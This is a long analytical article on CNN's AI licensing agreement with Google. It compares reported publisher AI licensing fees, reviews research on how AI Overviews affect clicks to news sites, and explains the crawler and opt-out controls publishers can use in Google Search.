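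The three features also differ in how closely they resemble the task in the EBU study. Article overviews, which start from one article, resemble it least. Multimedia cards also start from one article, but the model has to create graphics for them. Audio briefings resemble it most, since the system chooses among many stories, may draw on both licensed and crawled pages, and combines them into one script. The model could then attribute a detail from one newsroom's report to another newsroom. This makes the EBU results more relevant to briefings than to overviews, though producing a briefing doesn't require interpreting a user's question.

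Google has not published an error rate for the overviews, the briefings or the cards, though it may have tested the overviews internally. A few journalists could easily test the overviews by collecting several hundred from partners' pages, comparing each sentence with the article it summarises, and recording every unsupported statement, altered quotation and missing qualification. Partners could also check the overviews of their own stories, and CNN would have good reason to do so.

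In separate BBC research cited by the EBU, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. People blamed the news brand as well as the AI company. Just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, so many readers may not click through to check. In its lawsuit against Perplexity, CNN already complains that an AI product attributed false statements to it. In Google News, CNN's name would be on the page by agreement, and neither company has publicly explained how CNN can have a faulty overview corrected or removed.

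## How much might the deal be worth to CNN?

Neither CNN nor Google has published a price for the agreement. The Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg carried on the day of the announcement gave no figure. The 26 November update of *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), the public relations firm Everything-PR's list of more than 40 contracts, didn't give one either.

The price may never appear in company filings. Publicly traded American companies generally have to disclose an individual contract only if it matters to investors, and this one is probably too small for CNN's new owner to single out. Warner Bros. Discovery, the previous owner, expected the group of networks that included CNN to bring in $17 billion in 2026, according to TheWrap's *CNN Projected to Hit $1.8 Billion in Revenue, $600 Million in Profit*. A fee of $50 million a year, about the most that any news publisher is known to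 receive from one AI company, would be 0.3 per cent of that. Unnamed people who knew the contracts disclosed many of the prices now public for other publishers' deals, and CNN's may become public the same way. Until then, the best guide to CNN's price is what other publishers receive.

### What AI companies pay other publishers

The New York Times is probably the best match for CNN in size. It licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025. Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, nearly 1 per cent of the newspaper's 2024 revenue, according to *Amazon to Pay New York Times at Least $20 Million a Year*, a Wall Street Journal story republished in the Greek newspaper To Vima. In return, Amazon may train its models on the newspaper's articles and share summaries of them through Alexa, its voice assistant, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*. The licence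 also covers recipes from NYT Cooking and sports coverage from The Athletic.

News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post and The Times of London, has the two largest deals of any news publisher. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay it more than $250 million over five years. Meta agreed in March 2026 to pay it up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta can use both old and new articles in its chatbot and to train its AI models.

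Most publishers seem to get much less. In 2024 OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their work, according to Press Gazette. In September 2026 OpenAI signed two Indian newspaper groups for a reported $5 million and $3 million a year. Microsoft's recent deals have no public price. It pays the American magazine publisher People Inc. according to use and has not disclosed what it pays Nine, an Australian media company.

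In 2024 The Information reported that Google had agreed to pay News Corp $5 million to $6 million a year to develop AI-related content and products. That is the closest public price for an AI arrangement between Google and a large news publisher. A News Corp spokesperson firmly denied to Reuters that the company had licensed its journalism to Google for AI, as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions*. The spokesperson added that the two companies had a number of partnerships, so the denial concerned what the arrangement was, not whether Google was paying.

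| Publisher and buyer | Reported yearly payment | Length | What the payment covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | More than $50 million on average | Five years | Work from The Wall Street Journal, The Times, The Sun and dozens of other titles | Everything-PR |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million | At least three years | Archive and new articles, for a chatbot and training | Everything-PR |
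| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million | Multi-year | News, recipes and sport, for training and Alexa summaries | TheWrap |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI, 2023 | About $13 million | Three years | Work from Business Insider, Politico, Bild, Welt and other titles | Everything-PR |
| Financial Times and OpenAI, 2024 | $5–10 million | Multi-year | Archive and current reporting | Everything-PR |
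| News Corp and Google, 2024 | $5–6 million | Not public | Development of AI-related content and products | The Information |

These figures call for some caution. Everything-PR sells advice on how brands can appear in AI answers, and its list relays other outlets' reports. Most of those reports have not been confirmed by both parties to the deal. Only about one in five of the listed deals has a price, and the known prices skew towards the biggest publishers, so a typical contract is probably worth less than a typical price in the table. This skew matters less for CNN, a very large publisher, than it would for a local newspaper.

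### Why none of them is a close match

Amazon and Meta both bought training rights, but nobody outside CNN and Google knows whether Google did. If CNN licensed only previews and audio briefings in Google News, it sold less than The New York Times did and should expect a lower price.

CNN's archive could raise the price. The deals in the table are mainly for text, while CNN has more than four decades of television footage. An AI company could use that footage to train a video model or show clips beside an answer, and it couldn't get a similar archive from the Financial Times. But if CNN licensed only its web articles, the footage adds nothing to the fee.

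News Corp's deals also cover many publications. Its contract with OpenAI includes business news, tabloids and Australian regional papers, each with its own readers and archive, whereas CNN is one brand with several channels and editions. One way to allow for size is to compare fees with revenue. Amazon's fee to The New York Times equals nearly 1 per cent of the newspaper's revenue. The same share of CNN's revenue would be a little under $18 million a year. That estimate is still rough, because much of CNN's revenue comes from cable television, which has little to do with what its articles are worth to an AI company.

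The biggest difference may be the buyer. Media Operator's *Where are Google's AI licensing deals?* describes how Google extended its search bargain with publishers to AI. Publishers would let Google crawl their work for free, and Google would send them traffic. Google therefore has to pay only for content it can't get, or doesn't feel safe taking, under that arrangement. Amazon couldn't send The New York Times comparable traffic, so it had to offer money.

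Google has paid a high price for content at least once, in a 2024 deal with the discussion site Reddit that is reportedly worth about $60 million a year. Few other companies could replace Reddit's huge and constantly growing stock of conversations on almost every subject. But if CNN refused to license its report on a bridge closure, Google could probably get the same facts from Reuters or a local station.

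The number of partners also affects bargaining. An interviewee in the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* said that OpenAI appeared to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, while Google signed a handful more. A publisher that expects to be the only one chosen can hold out for a high fee. But CNN joined a programme with more than 400 publications, and Google could run its features without CNN, though they would be less attractive to American readers.

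### What "extended display rights" are worth

Ponsford (2025), in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, pointed out that OpenAI and Microsoft talked about licensing in their deals, while Google spoke of "extended display rights" and delivery methods. The wording matters for the price as well as for the law, because a publisher selling only display and delivery would have a weak case for the sort of fee Amazon pays for training.

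But Google's reason for making a payment may have little to do with the official description. Google has distributed at least $1 billion to publishers through News Showcase since 2020, and Ponsford writes that people in the industry widely see the scheme as a way to win goodwill and lobby. If so, Google set those fees partly by how much it valued each publisher's goodwill, and it would value CNN's highly.

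Google's language has since moved closer to that of its competitors. Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* on a policy paper in which the company said it was exploring new types of AI partnership. In October Google acknowledged paying for the "use" of articles as well as their delivery, and MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) called the scheme a licensing programme. Payments for use could be larger than payments for display, but Google has not said it raised its rates when it changed its wording.

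The Showcase total of a billion dollars over about five years works out to about $200 million a year worldwide. If the News AI pilot had the same annual budget and divided it equally among 400 publications, each would get $500,000 a year. A national network would presumably get far more than a small local paper, but a fee of $50 million would give CNN a quarter of the budget. Google could easily afford a bigger budget, since by Ponsford's figures it earns at least £20 billion a year from online advertising in Britain alone. Still, the calculation makes a fee near the top of the range look less likely.

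### Who bears the risk

How much CNN earns also depends on the form of payment, which neither company has disclosed. Under a fixed fee, Google would pay the same amount however many people read the article overviews. Google would therefore overpay if the features failed, and CNN would be underpaid if they became very popular. A fixed fee would suit CNN well for a feature that Google still calls experimental, as long as the contract is short enough for CNN to ask for more if the feature succeeds.

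Payment per use moves the risk of failure to the publisher. Suppose Google paid a made-up rate of one cent each time it showed an overview of a CNN story. CNN would need 500 million showings a year to earn $5 million. If Google moved the overviews to a less prominent place, CNN's income would fall even though its journalism had not changed. The publisher also has to trust the buyer's count or get the right to inspect it. Reach, which owns the British newspapers the Mirror and the Express, accepted usage-based payment from Amazon in 2026, but the price is not public.

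Under a revenue-sharing deal, the publisher's income depends on how well the product does. ProRata, a small AI company, gives publishers half the revenue from its answer engine, and Perplexity shares advertising revenue with USA Today's owner. Even a half share is worth little if the product makes little money. Revenue sharing would also be hard to apply to Google News, because Google would first have to work out how much of its income each article overview had earned.

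Some AI companies pay partly in products. OpenAI's September 2026 deal with Village Media, a Canadian publisher of local news, combines funding with technical support and API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models. Credits cost the AI company less than their list price. The publisher can't spend them on reporters' salaries, so their value depends on whether it would have bought the product anyway.

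Contracts can mix these forms. The data company Snowflake reportedly signed six-figure deals with publishers in 2026 that combine flat fees with payment for use. The flat fee protects the publisher if a product fails, and the usage payments let the publisher earn more if the product does well.

Google is testing another form of payment outside the News AI pilot, in the scheme that The Information found was paying about 100 digital publishers. Google pays when it judges that a publisher's work contributed "significantly" to an AI answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that they saw screenshots of a Search Console panel, which shows publishers a monthly sum with no explanation of how Google calculated it. One person described the scheme to them as "quite black box".

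Under that method the publisher bears nearly all the risk, since Google runs the product, decides which articles mattered and sets the rate. Publishers can limit their losses by leaving at any time, and trying it costs them little. Davies and Guaglione found that it appealed more to small and mid-sized publishers than to large ones. A small website may be glad of any payment, but a network that could get a guaranteed fee has less reason to accept an amount it can't check. Davies and Guaglione also note that Google has avoided the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI signed, which is another reason to doubt that CNN got one.

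### An illustration using CNN's revenue

CNN's finances became public in January 2026, after its owners had for several years reported them together with those of other networks. Warner Bros. Discovery, which was planning to split in two, included forecasts for CNN in a filing to shareholders. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How profitable is CNN?* (2026) reported that the company expected CNN to have revenue of $1.8 billion in 2026 and about $600 million in EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a common measure of operating profit.

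If Google paid CNN $5 million a year, near what it reportedly paid News Corp, the fee would be about 0.3 per cent of CNN's expected revenue for 2026, or roughly one day's revenue. A fee of $50 million a year, based on News Corp's deal with Meta, would be 2.8 per cent, or about ten days' revenue. This range is an illustration based on other companies' contracts, not an estimate of what Google agreed to pay, and the true figure could lie outside it.

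The fee would matter more to CNN's profit. CNN has already paid for the journalism it is licensing, so most of the money would be profit. The rest would go to lawyers, engineers and any outside photographers who are owed fees. The low fee would equal 0.8 per cent of expected EBITDA and the high one 8.3 per cent. The filing also forecast that EBITDA would fall by about $100 million in 2027 before recovering, and a new fee of $50 million a year could cover half of that fall.

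These percentages rest on forecasts that Warner Bros. Discovery had a reason to make attractive. It was trying to persuade shareholders to accept Netflix's offer for its studios and streaming business. Shareholders would keep the television networks in a separate company, so the offer looked better if the networks seemed valuable. Paramount, which was making a rival bid, argued that they were worth almost nothing. However, the revenue forecast for 2026 matches the $1.8 billion that CNN reportedly took in during 2023. If the real figure were 10 per cent lower, the high fee would rise from 2.8 to 3.1 per cent of revenue, which makes little difference to the comparison.

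The fee is probably in the lower half of the range, given Google's history, the size of the programme and the modest features announced so far. I would be surprised if it exceeded $25 million unless the deal included training or a large part of the video archive.

### The Meta deal and CNN's other AI income

CNN also earns AI income from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In December 2025 Meta confirmed that CNN was among the publishers supplying news to its AI chatbot. The others included Fox News, USA Today, People Inc. and the French group Le Monde. The chatbot can draw on their current reporting and link to their sites when it answers questions about the news. Everything-PR lists the contracts as multi-year but gives no prices.

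News Corp's later deal shows that Meta will pay a lot for journalism, but CNN won't necessarily get a similar sum. The December contracts, as described, cover the use of current news in answers. News Corp's contract also covers its archive and the use of its content for training.

Everything-PR lists only Google and Meta as CNN's AI licensees. There may be others, since CNN has mentioned "multiple commercial partnerships" without naming them all. CNN also tried to reach a deal with Perplexity in 2025, before suing it.

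CNN already licenses video and reports to other broadcasters through CNN Newsource, so it has experience of selling the same footage many times. It can do the same with AI companies as long as the licences are not exclusive. If Google and Meta each paid $5 million, the two deals would provide about 0.6 per cent of CNN's revenue. At $50 million each, they would provide 5.6 per cent, which would make AI companies an important group of customers, though still a small one compared with cable distributors and advertisers.

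### Can licensing pay for journalism?

Sicurella describes AI partnerships as a new revenue stream for publishers, and Katz calls the money potentially valuable. Assuming a journalist costs about $200,000 a year in salary, benefits and travel, even the low fee of $5 million would pay for 25 journalists at CNN, and $50 million would pay for 250. But neither company has said that the money must go to the newsroom, and CNN's owner could instead use it to reduce debt or build a streaming service.

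The fee would offset only part of the decline in CNN's core revenue, which Warner Bros. Discovery expected to fall by about 4 per cent a year. If nearly all of the $1.8 billion is core revenue, the loss in the first year would be about $72 million. The low fee would replace 7 per cent of that and the high fee about 70 per cent. The fee stays roughly the same each year, but the losses add up. After four years at that rate, annual core revenue would be about $270 million lower than at the start.

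CNN's management is relying on "new platform revenue" to fill the gap. The filing forecast that this would reach $600 million by 2030 and that total revenue would rise to $2.2 billion. Most of the new money would presumably come from products like CNN's website paywall and its streaming subscription, All Access. It is unclear from summaries of the filing whether "new platform revenue" includes payments from AI companies. Even if it does, a $50 million licence would supply only a twelfth of the target.

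The other worry is that the payments may replace existing ones. The June report relayed by PYMNTS suggests that fees from the AI pilot will eventually replace the annual Showcase fees. Suppose a newspaper gets $1 million a year under the old programme and $1.2 million under the new one. Its AI deal may be described as worth $1.2 million, but its income rises by only $200,000, and it may have given Google broader rights in exchange.

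Before its 2024 arrangement with News Corp to develop AI content, Google had ended a different content partnership with the company's Wall Street Journal, and the newspaper laid people off as a result. The Information found the same pattern elsewhere, with technology companies funding AI projects while cutting other payments to news organisations. News executives complained that the companies changed strategy too often. The new money was for developing AI content and products, so it would not necessarily have paid for the lost jobs.

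This evidence is stronger for publishers that depended on Showcase than for CNN. CNN's whole fee from Google may be additional income if it had no Showcase contract, but if it had one, only the increase over its Showcase payments would be new. CNN would also have to subtract any advertising and subscription income it loses when people get its news from Google without visiting its site.

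## Do AI features send readers to publishers or keep them on Google?

CNN and Google both hope the new AI features will bring "engaged audiences", but neither company has defined the phrase. It could include someone who listens to a five-minute audio briefing in the Google News app, but CNN can show that person an advertisement or offer a subscription only if they come to its own site or app. Referral traffic, the visits that come from links on another service, is therefore a more useful measure for a publisher.

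An AI preview can raise or lower that traffic. Suppose 1,000 people see the headline of the bridge story on CNN's page in Google News, and 300 of them click. If Google adds an article overview, 60 of those 300 stop there because they only wanted to know whether the bridge was open. Another 20, who would have scrolled past the headline, read about the cracked girder in the overview and click to learn more. CNN then gets 260 visits instead of 300. If the overview instead satisfied 10 people and attracted 50, CNN would get 340. Because an overview loses some visits and gains others, nobody can work out the net effect without measuring it.

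### What AI Overviews do to clicks in Search

Most of the research concerns AI Overviews in Google Search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on data from 900 American adults who let an app record the web pages they visited in March 2025. Pew repeated their 68,879 different Google searches in April and found that 18 per cent produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the Overview on only 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

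AI may not be responsible for the whole gap, because Google shows Overviews more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 60 per cent of searches that began with a question word produced one, compared with only 8 per cent of searches of one or two words. Somebody who types "CNN" almost certainly means to visit CNN, but a person asking how tall a bridge is may leave without clicking, even if no Overview appears.

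In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data with a statistical model that accounted for the length and wording of each search and each person's general tendency to click. People still clicked less when there was an Overview. The researchers decline to say that Overviews caused the difference, because they only observed people's searches and the wording of a search doesn't fully reveal what the person wanted.

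An experiment can settle that question by randomly choosing who sees the AI answers. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For two weeks in January and February 2026, the participants kept an extension installed, a small program that can alter web pages as they load. It left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95 per cent of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

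When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks on unpaid links to outside sites, compared with 0.61 for people whose Overview the extension had hidden. The Overviews therefore cut these clicks by about 38 per cent and raised the share of searches without any from 54 to 72 per cent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference.

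The Overviews reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search when they appeared at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 per cent of them. Those lower down had no measurable effect. Google doesn't choose positions at random, though, so the searches with a lower Overview may have differed in other ways.

The 38 per cent figure applies only to searches with an Overview, which made up about 42 per cent of the total. Averaged over all searches, the loss is roughly 15 per cent of clicks. The experiment also left out phones and counted clicks to every kind of website, so news sites may do better or worse than the average.

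The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their queries. Those who stayed clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary Search. But many left early, and some installed other extensions to avoid AI Mode, so those who remained probably liked it more than most people do.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used observational data to estimate how AI Overviews affected search visits to Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but began doing so in the European Union only in early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe. The researchers compared monthly search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits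 to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. After May 2024, the English articles lost about 5 per cent of their search visits relative to the other two editions.

This comparison removes influences that affect every language alike, such as the summer holidays. It can't remove one that affected only English-language readers at the same time, for example if Americans moved to chatbots faster than Germans did. The 5 per cent is also an average that includes many people who never saw an Overview, such as English Wikipedia's readers outside the United States, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

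### Why news traffic is falling

Publishers have lost far more search traffic than these studies would predict. Chartbeat, which measures readership for thousands of news and media sites, reports in *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* that page views from Google Search fell 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. The biggest sites lost 22 per cent and the smallest 60 per cent. By September 2026 the yearly decline had reached 40 per cent, according to *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026).

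AI Overviews were already common in the United States at the start of that period, so a year-on-year comparison captures only the effect of their growth since then. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, removing them entirely made a difference of only about 15 per cent. Unless Overviews hurt news sites much more than other sites, something else must be contributing to the decline.

Chatbots are one possible cause of lost search traffic, because people can use them instead of searching. *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, an article in UCLA Anderson Review, links their adoption to fewer web searches. It also reports that Business Insider lost 55 per cent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. AI Overviews had been standard in the United States for only the last of those three years. Google also changes how it ranks pages several times a year, which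 can move visits from one publisher to another even without AI answers.

Chatbots take readers from publishers and send few back. Their referrals account for less than 1 per cent of page views in Chartbeat's network, even though visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year.

Publishers' total readership has held up better than their search traffic. Chartbeat recorded an average of 7.64 billion page views a week in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, a 6 per cent fall that it considers normal after a year with so many elections. Readers increasingly moved between pages on the same site or arrived from emails, apps and private messages. Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* that a lower search share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer readers, since other sources may have grown.

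Other counts look much worse, partly because of when they begin. A chart in Flynn and Fischer's *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (2026) shows US visits to top news sites falling by 30 per cent between November 2024 and August 2026. The starting month included a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

*NYT traffic gains 11%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 10 of the 50 biggest English-language news sites had more visits in October 2026 than a year earlier. The New York Times was the only one of the top ten to grow. It covered the midterm elections heavily, was adding subscribers, and had become more prominent in Google's results after a change to the ranking system in the spring. Its readers use the same Google search as other sites' readers, so AI Overviews alone don't determine how much traffic a news site gets.

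### CNN's traffic

CNN's visits from unpaid search results fell 61 per cent, from 124.4 million in July 2024 to 48.4 million in July 2026, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*. That was the steepest drop among the ten biggest American news sites. The figures are estimates by the research company Similarweb, which Press Gazette analysed, and not CNN's own counts.

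July 2024 is a high starting point for comparison because Americans were searching for news far more than usual. A gunman tried to kill Donald Trump that month, and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race eight days later. CNN also began charging some of its readers that October, and a paywall can reduce visits from every source.

Lost search traffic accounts for only part of CNN's decline. Search Engine Land's *News site traffic is shrinking* reports that CNN had 323 million visits in July 2025, 38 per cent fewer than a year earlier, which implies about 520 million in July 2024. CNN's monthly visits therefore fell by nearly 200 million in one year, while its visits from search fell by 76 million over two years. Most of the one-year loss was probably in visits from other sources, such as people going straight to the home page or following links on social media.

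The fall has continued. Rijo reports 313.3 million visits to CNN in August 2026, 25 per cent fewer than in August 2025, though the figure comes from a worldwide ranking that isn't directly comparable with the American one. All these losses came before CNN signed with Google in October, so the deal can't have caused them, but they may have made a guaranteed payment more attractive.

### Google's evidence

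Google denies that its AI features have caused a collapse in traffic. In August 2025 its head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total unpaid clicks from Search to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the reader doesn't quickly return to the results. She also criticised the methods of outside studies.

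Google can count every click, which no outside researcher can do, so the statement deserves some weight. But Google published no data or charts to support it, as Search Engine Roundtable noted at the time. Reid's comparison also began after AI Overviews had launched in the United States, so it would not show any loss of clicks that came with the launch.

Reid could be right about the whole web even if news publishers are losing readers. If people click on 10 per cent fewer results per search but make 11 per cent more searches, the total number of clicks hardly changes. Clicks may also have moved from news sites to other kinds of sites. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found discussions on Reddit attracted more comments and more commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

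Agarwal and Sen's experiment offers little support for either of Reid's explanations. People who saw Overviews searched about as often as people who didn't, although two weeks may be too short for habits to change. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen reported that people who had seen Overviews and clicked through to outside sites stayed there about as long as the others and were no less likely to leave immediately.

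### Preferred Sources

Google's Preferred Sources feature lets people choose news outlets to see more often in the "Top stories" section of Search. Google reported in December 2025 that when someone picks a site, "they click to that site twice as much on average". People had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources by then, and more than 600,000 by August 2026, when Google gave publishers a button to put on their own pages. The choices now also affect the links people see in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

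The tool probably produces some extra clicks, because it shows people more links to the outlets they like. But the doubling doesn't measure how many, since people who like CNN are the most likely to choose it. Suppose people who pick CNN click on it six times a month, and everyone else who sees it in Search clicks on it three times. The first group clicks twice as much, but its members might have clicked six times without the tool.

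Google didn't specify whether it compared these people with other users or with their own earlier behaviour. A before-and-after comparison would be better but could still mislead. People may choose CNN in the week a war begins, when they would have read more of it anyway. Some extra clicks could also replace visits readers would have made through CNN's app.

To measure the tool's effect, Google could offer it to a random half of its users and count visits to CNN from everyone in both halves, including those who ignored the offer. Interest in CNN would be about the same in each half, so any difference would come from the tool.

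Preferred Sources is open to publishers without a contract, so CNN would have received those clicks even without signing the October agreement.

### From Search to Google News

Nobody appears to have published click figures for article overviews or audio briefings, which Google began testing in December 2025. Google's announcements describe links and attribution but don't report how many people follow them. Loew gave no figures when Google expanded the briefings in August. PPC Land reported at the launch that the analyst Greg Sterling had asked whether the overviews would reduce clicks. Glenn Gabe, who first spotted the overviews, answered that Google was at least paying the publishers.

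The results from Search don't transfer easily to Google News. Only about 5 per cent of the AI Overviews in Pew's study linked to a news site, so the study is mostly about other kinds of information. People often use Search for questions that a sentence can answer. A reader who opens CNN's page in Google News has already chosen CNN and presumably wants to read news, which should make a click more likely.

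An AI Overview also pushes the ordinary links down the page, and a reader who clicks may choose a competitor. An article overview leads only to the CNN story it previews, so it might work like a book's blurb. But according to Schwartz, the overviews appear at the top of the publication's page, and in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the summaries at the top were the ones that reduced clicks.

Older research on Google News gives publishers some reason for hope. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite one study that found traffic to other publishers fell after Google News removed Associated Press stories, and two that found Spanish publishers lost visits when the service was unavailable in Spain. Google News therefore seems to have helped people find articles they would otherwise have missed. But it showed headlines and short extracts then. An overview that lists key takeaways reveals more of the story,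 so it falls somewhere between the old Google News and an AI Overview.

The effect of an audio briefing depends more on what it replaces. CNN loses a visit if listeners would otherwise have played a CNN podcast or read its app, but if they would have played music, it loses nothing and may gain a little recognition. The multimedia cards in the "For You" feed have the best chance of bringing CNN new readers, because they reach people who weren't looking for it.

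Google could test all three features by showing them to a random half of its users. It would need to count visits to CNN from every source, because a reader who gets the news from an overview might also skip CNN's home page later that day.

### How many lost visits would a fee cover?

A fee can leave CNN better off even if it loses some readers to the features. If Google paid $10 million a year and CNN earned two cents per visit, the fee would make up for 500 million lost visits a year. These numbers are invented, but the break-even number of lost visits is always the fee divided by what CNN earns per visit.

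| Yearly fee | CNN earns $10 per 1,000 visits | $20 per 1,000 visits | $40 per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 500 million visits | 250 million | 125 million |
| $10 million | 1 billion | 500 million | 250 million |
| $25 million | 2.5 billion | 1.25 billion | 625 million |

The invented rate of $20 is plausible, because Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site with advertising earns between $8.99 and $30.81 per thousand page views. If each visitor opened one page, the $10 million fee would cover about 1.1 billion lost visits at the low rate and 325 million at the high one. If each visitor opened two pages, it would cover half as many.

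If one visit in 20,000 led to a $100 subscription, a thousand visits would bring in another $5 on average, and the break-even point would fall from 500 million visits to 400 million. Even without subscriptions, it would fall to 400 million if $2 million of the fee replaced payments under an older contract. Agarwal and Sen mention other benefits of visits that a licensing payment may not replace, such as learning about the audience and having the chance to turn occasional visitors into regular ones.

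At the August 2026 rate, CNN gets about 3.8 billion visits a year, so losing 500 million would mean losing 13 per cent of them. Article overviews on one desktop page of Google News are unlikely to cause such a large loss. The risk would grow if the contract let Google use the same material on phones, in the Gemini app or in Search.

This calculation should count only the visits that CNN loses because of the deal. Google doesn't need a paid licence to show AI Overviews based on CNN's public pages, and people will keep using chatbots whether or not CNN signs. Suppose CNN loses 500 million visits next year, but would have lost 400 million of them without the deal. The deal is then responsible for 100 million lost visits, worth $2 million at the invented rate, so the $10 million fee leaves CNN $8 million better off than if it had refused. CNN could still feel no richer than the year before, because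 the fee would only just cover the $10 million lost from all 500 million visits.

Refusing wouldn't save all of the remaining 100 million visits either. If CNN stayed out, Google could still offer readers overviews of the same events from Axios or The Washington Post, and some of CNN's readers might accept those.

The deal would be worth less to CNN if Google had made its payment conditional on CNN staying in AI Overviews, because any visits CNN could have kept by opting out would then count as a cost. At two cents a visit, losing 300 million such visits would offset $6 million of the $10 million fee.

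## Can a news publisher refuse Google's AI and stay in search?

Since 31 August 2026, any website has been able to leave AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving Google's ordinary search results. Google had been testing the setting since June, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reported its worldwide release. Before the test, a publisher that wanted to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers also had to give up part of its search listing.

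Few publishers seem to have used the new setting so far. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the British site Trusted Reviews, as saying "Everyone is holding off." Publishers don't yet know how many readers they would lose by opting out.

### Which control governs what

Google collects pages for Search with a crawler called Googlebot. One copy of a CNN article can supply the link in the results, the snippet beneath it and material for an AI Overview. CNN therefore can't allow a search crawler and block an AI crawler, as it could with a company that runs them separately. To stay in search, it has to allow Googlebot and then restrict how Google uses the copy.

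The bluntest method is to block Googlebot in robots.txt. Google then can't read the story, but it may still list the address, without a description, if other sites link to it. To keep the page out of Search altogether, a publisher can add a "noindex" tag to the page's code. Googlebot has to visit the page to see the tag, so the page may still be listed if the publisher also blocks Googlebot.

Snippet controls do less damage. A "nosnippet" tag removes the extract under the headline, and "max-snippet" limits its length. According to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, the company's older controls over extracts and image previews also apply to AI Overviews. A page can appear in an AI answer only if it is eligible for a snippet, so "nosnippet" keeps the bridge story out. But the story then appears in the ordinary results as a headline with no text beneath it, while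 competitors' headlines still have extracts. Until June 2026, this was the main way for a publisher to leave AI Overviews and stay in the index.

Google-Extended deals mostly with training. Publishers list it in robots.txt to tell Google not to train future Gemini models on the copies Googlebot makes of their pages. It has no crawler of its own. According to PPC Land, it also covers grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, a Google service for software developers. Grounding means giving a model a page as source material for its answer.

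Penske Media, a magazine publisher that sued Google in September 2025, alleged that Google kept training the AI in Search on publishers' work after they had opted out of training. In its current help page, *Search generative AI control*, Google tells publishers to use Google-Extended to limit training of the models behind Search's AI answers too. If Google applies it that way, it has dealt with Penske's complaint for future training, although limiting training may not mean stopping it entirely.

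The new opt-out is a Search Console setting called "Search generative AI", which lets a site's owner include the site (the default) or exclude it. Within a day or two of an exclusion going live, Google stops linking to the site in AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features of Discover, and stops using the site's pages to write the answers there. Some pages take longer to disappear because Google stores copies in several systems. Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank the site in the rest of Search, though it may still use the pages to improve Search generally, for instance to help its systems understand the language of queries.

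Google's help page gives examples of owners setting the opt-out for a single directory, so CNN could presumably exclude only its business section. PPC Land, however, describes the opt-out as working only for a whole domain. Controls for individual pages are due by 3 March 2027.

| Control | What it stops | What the publisher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking Googlebot | Google reading the page, for Search or for AI answers in Search | Nearly all visits from Search |
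| "noindex" | Any listing in Search | All visits from Search to that page |
| "nosnippet" | Extracts in the results, and use in AI Overviews and AI Mode | The text under its headline, and links in AI answers |
| Google-Extended | Training of Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Possible links in Gemini's answers |
| Search generative AI control | Links and grounding in AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI features in Discover | All visits from those features |

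The article overviews in Google News are not among the features that the new opt-out covers. Google makes those from partners' articles, under contract.

### What opting out costs

Since June 2026 Search Console has reported how often a site's pages appear in AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date, but not how often people click. CNN can't use the appearance count alone to estimate how many visits it would lose by opting out. If its links hypothetically appeared in AI answers 50 million times in a month, it would lose 500,000 visits if one appearance in a hundred led to a click, but 50,000 if one in a thousand did.

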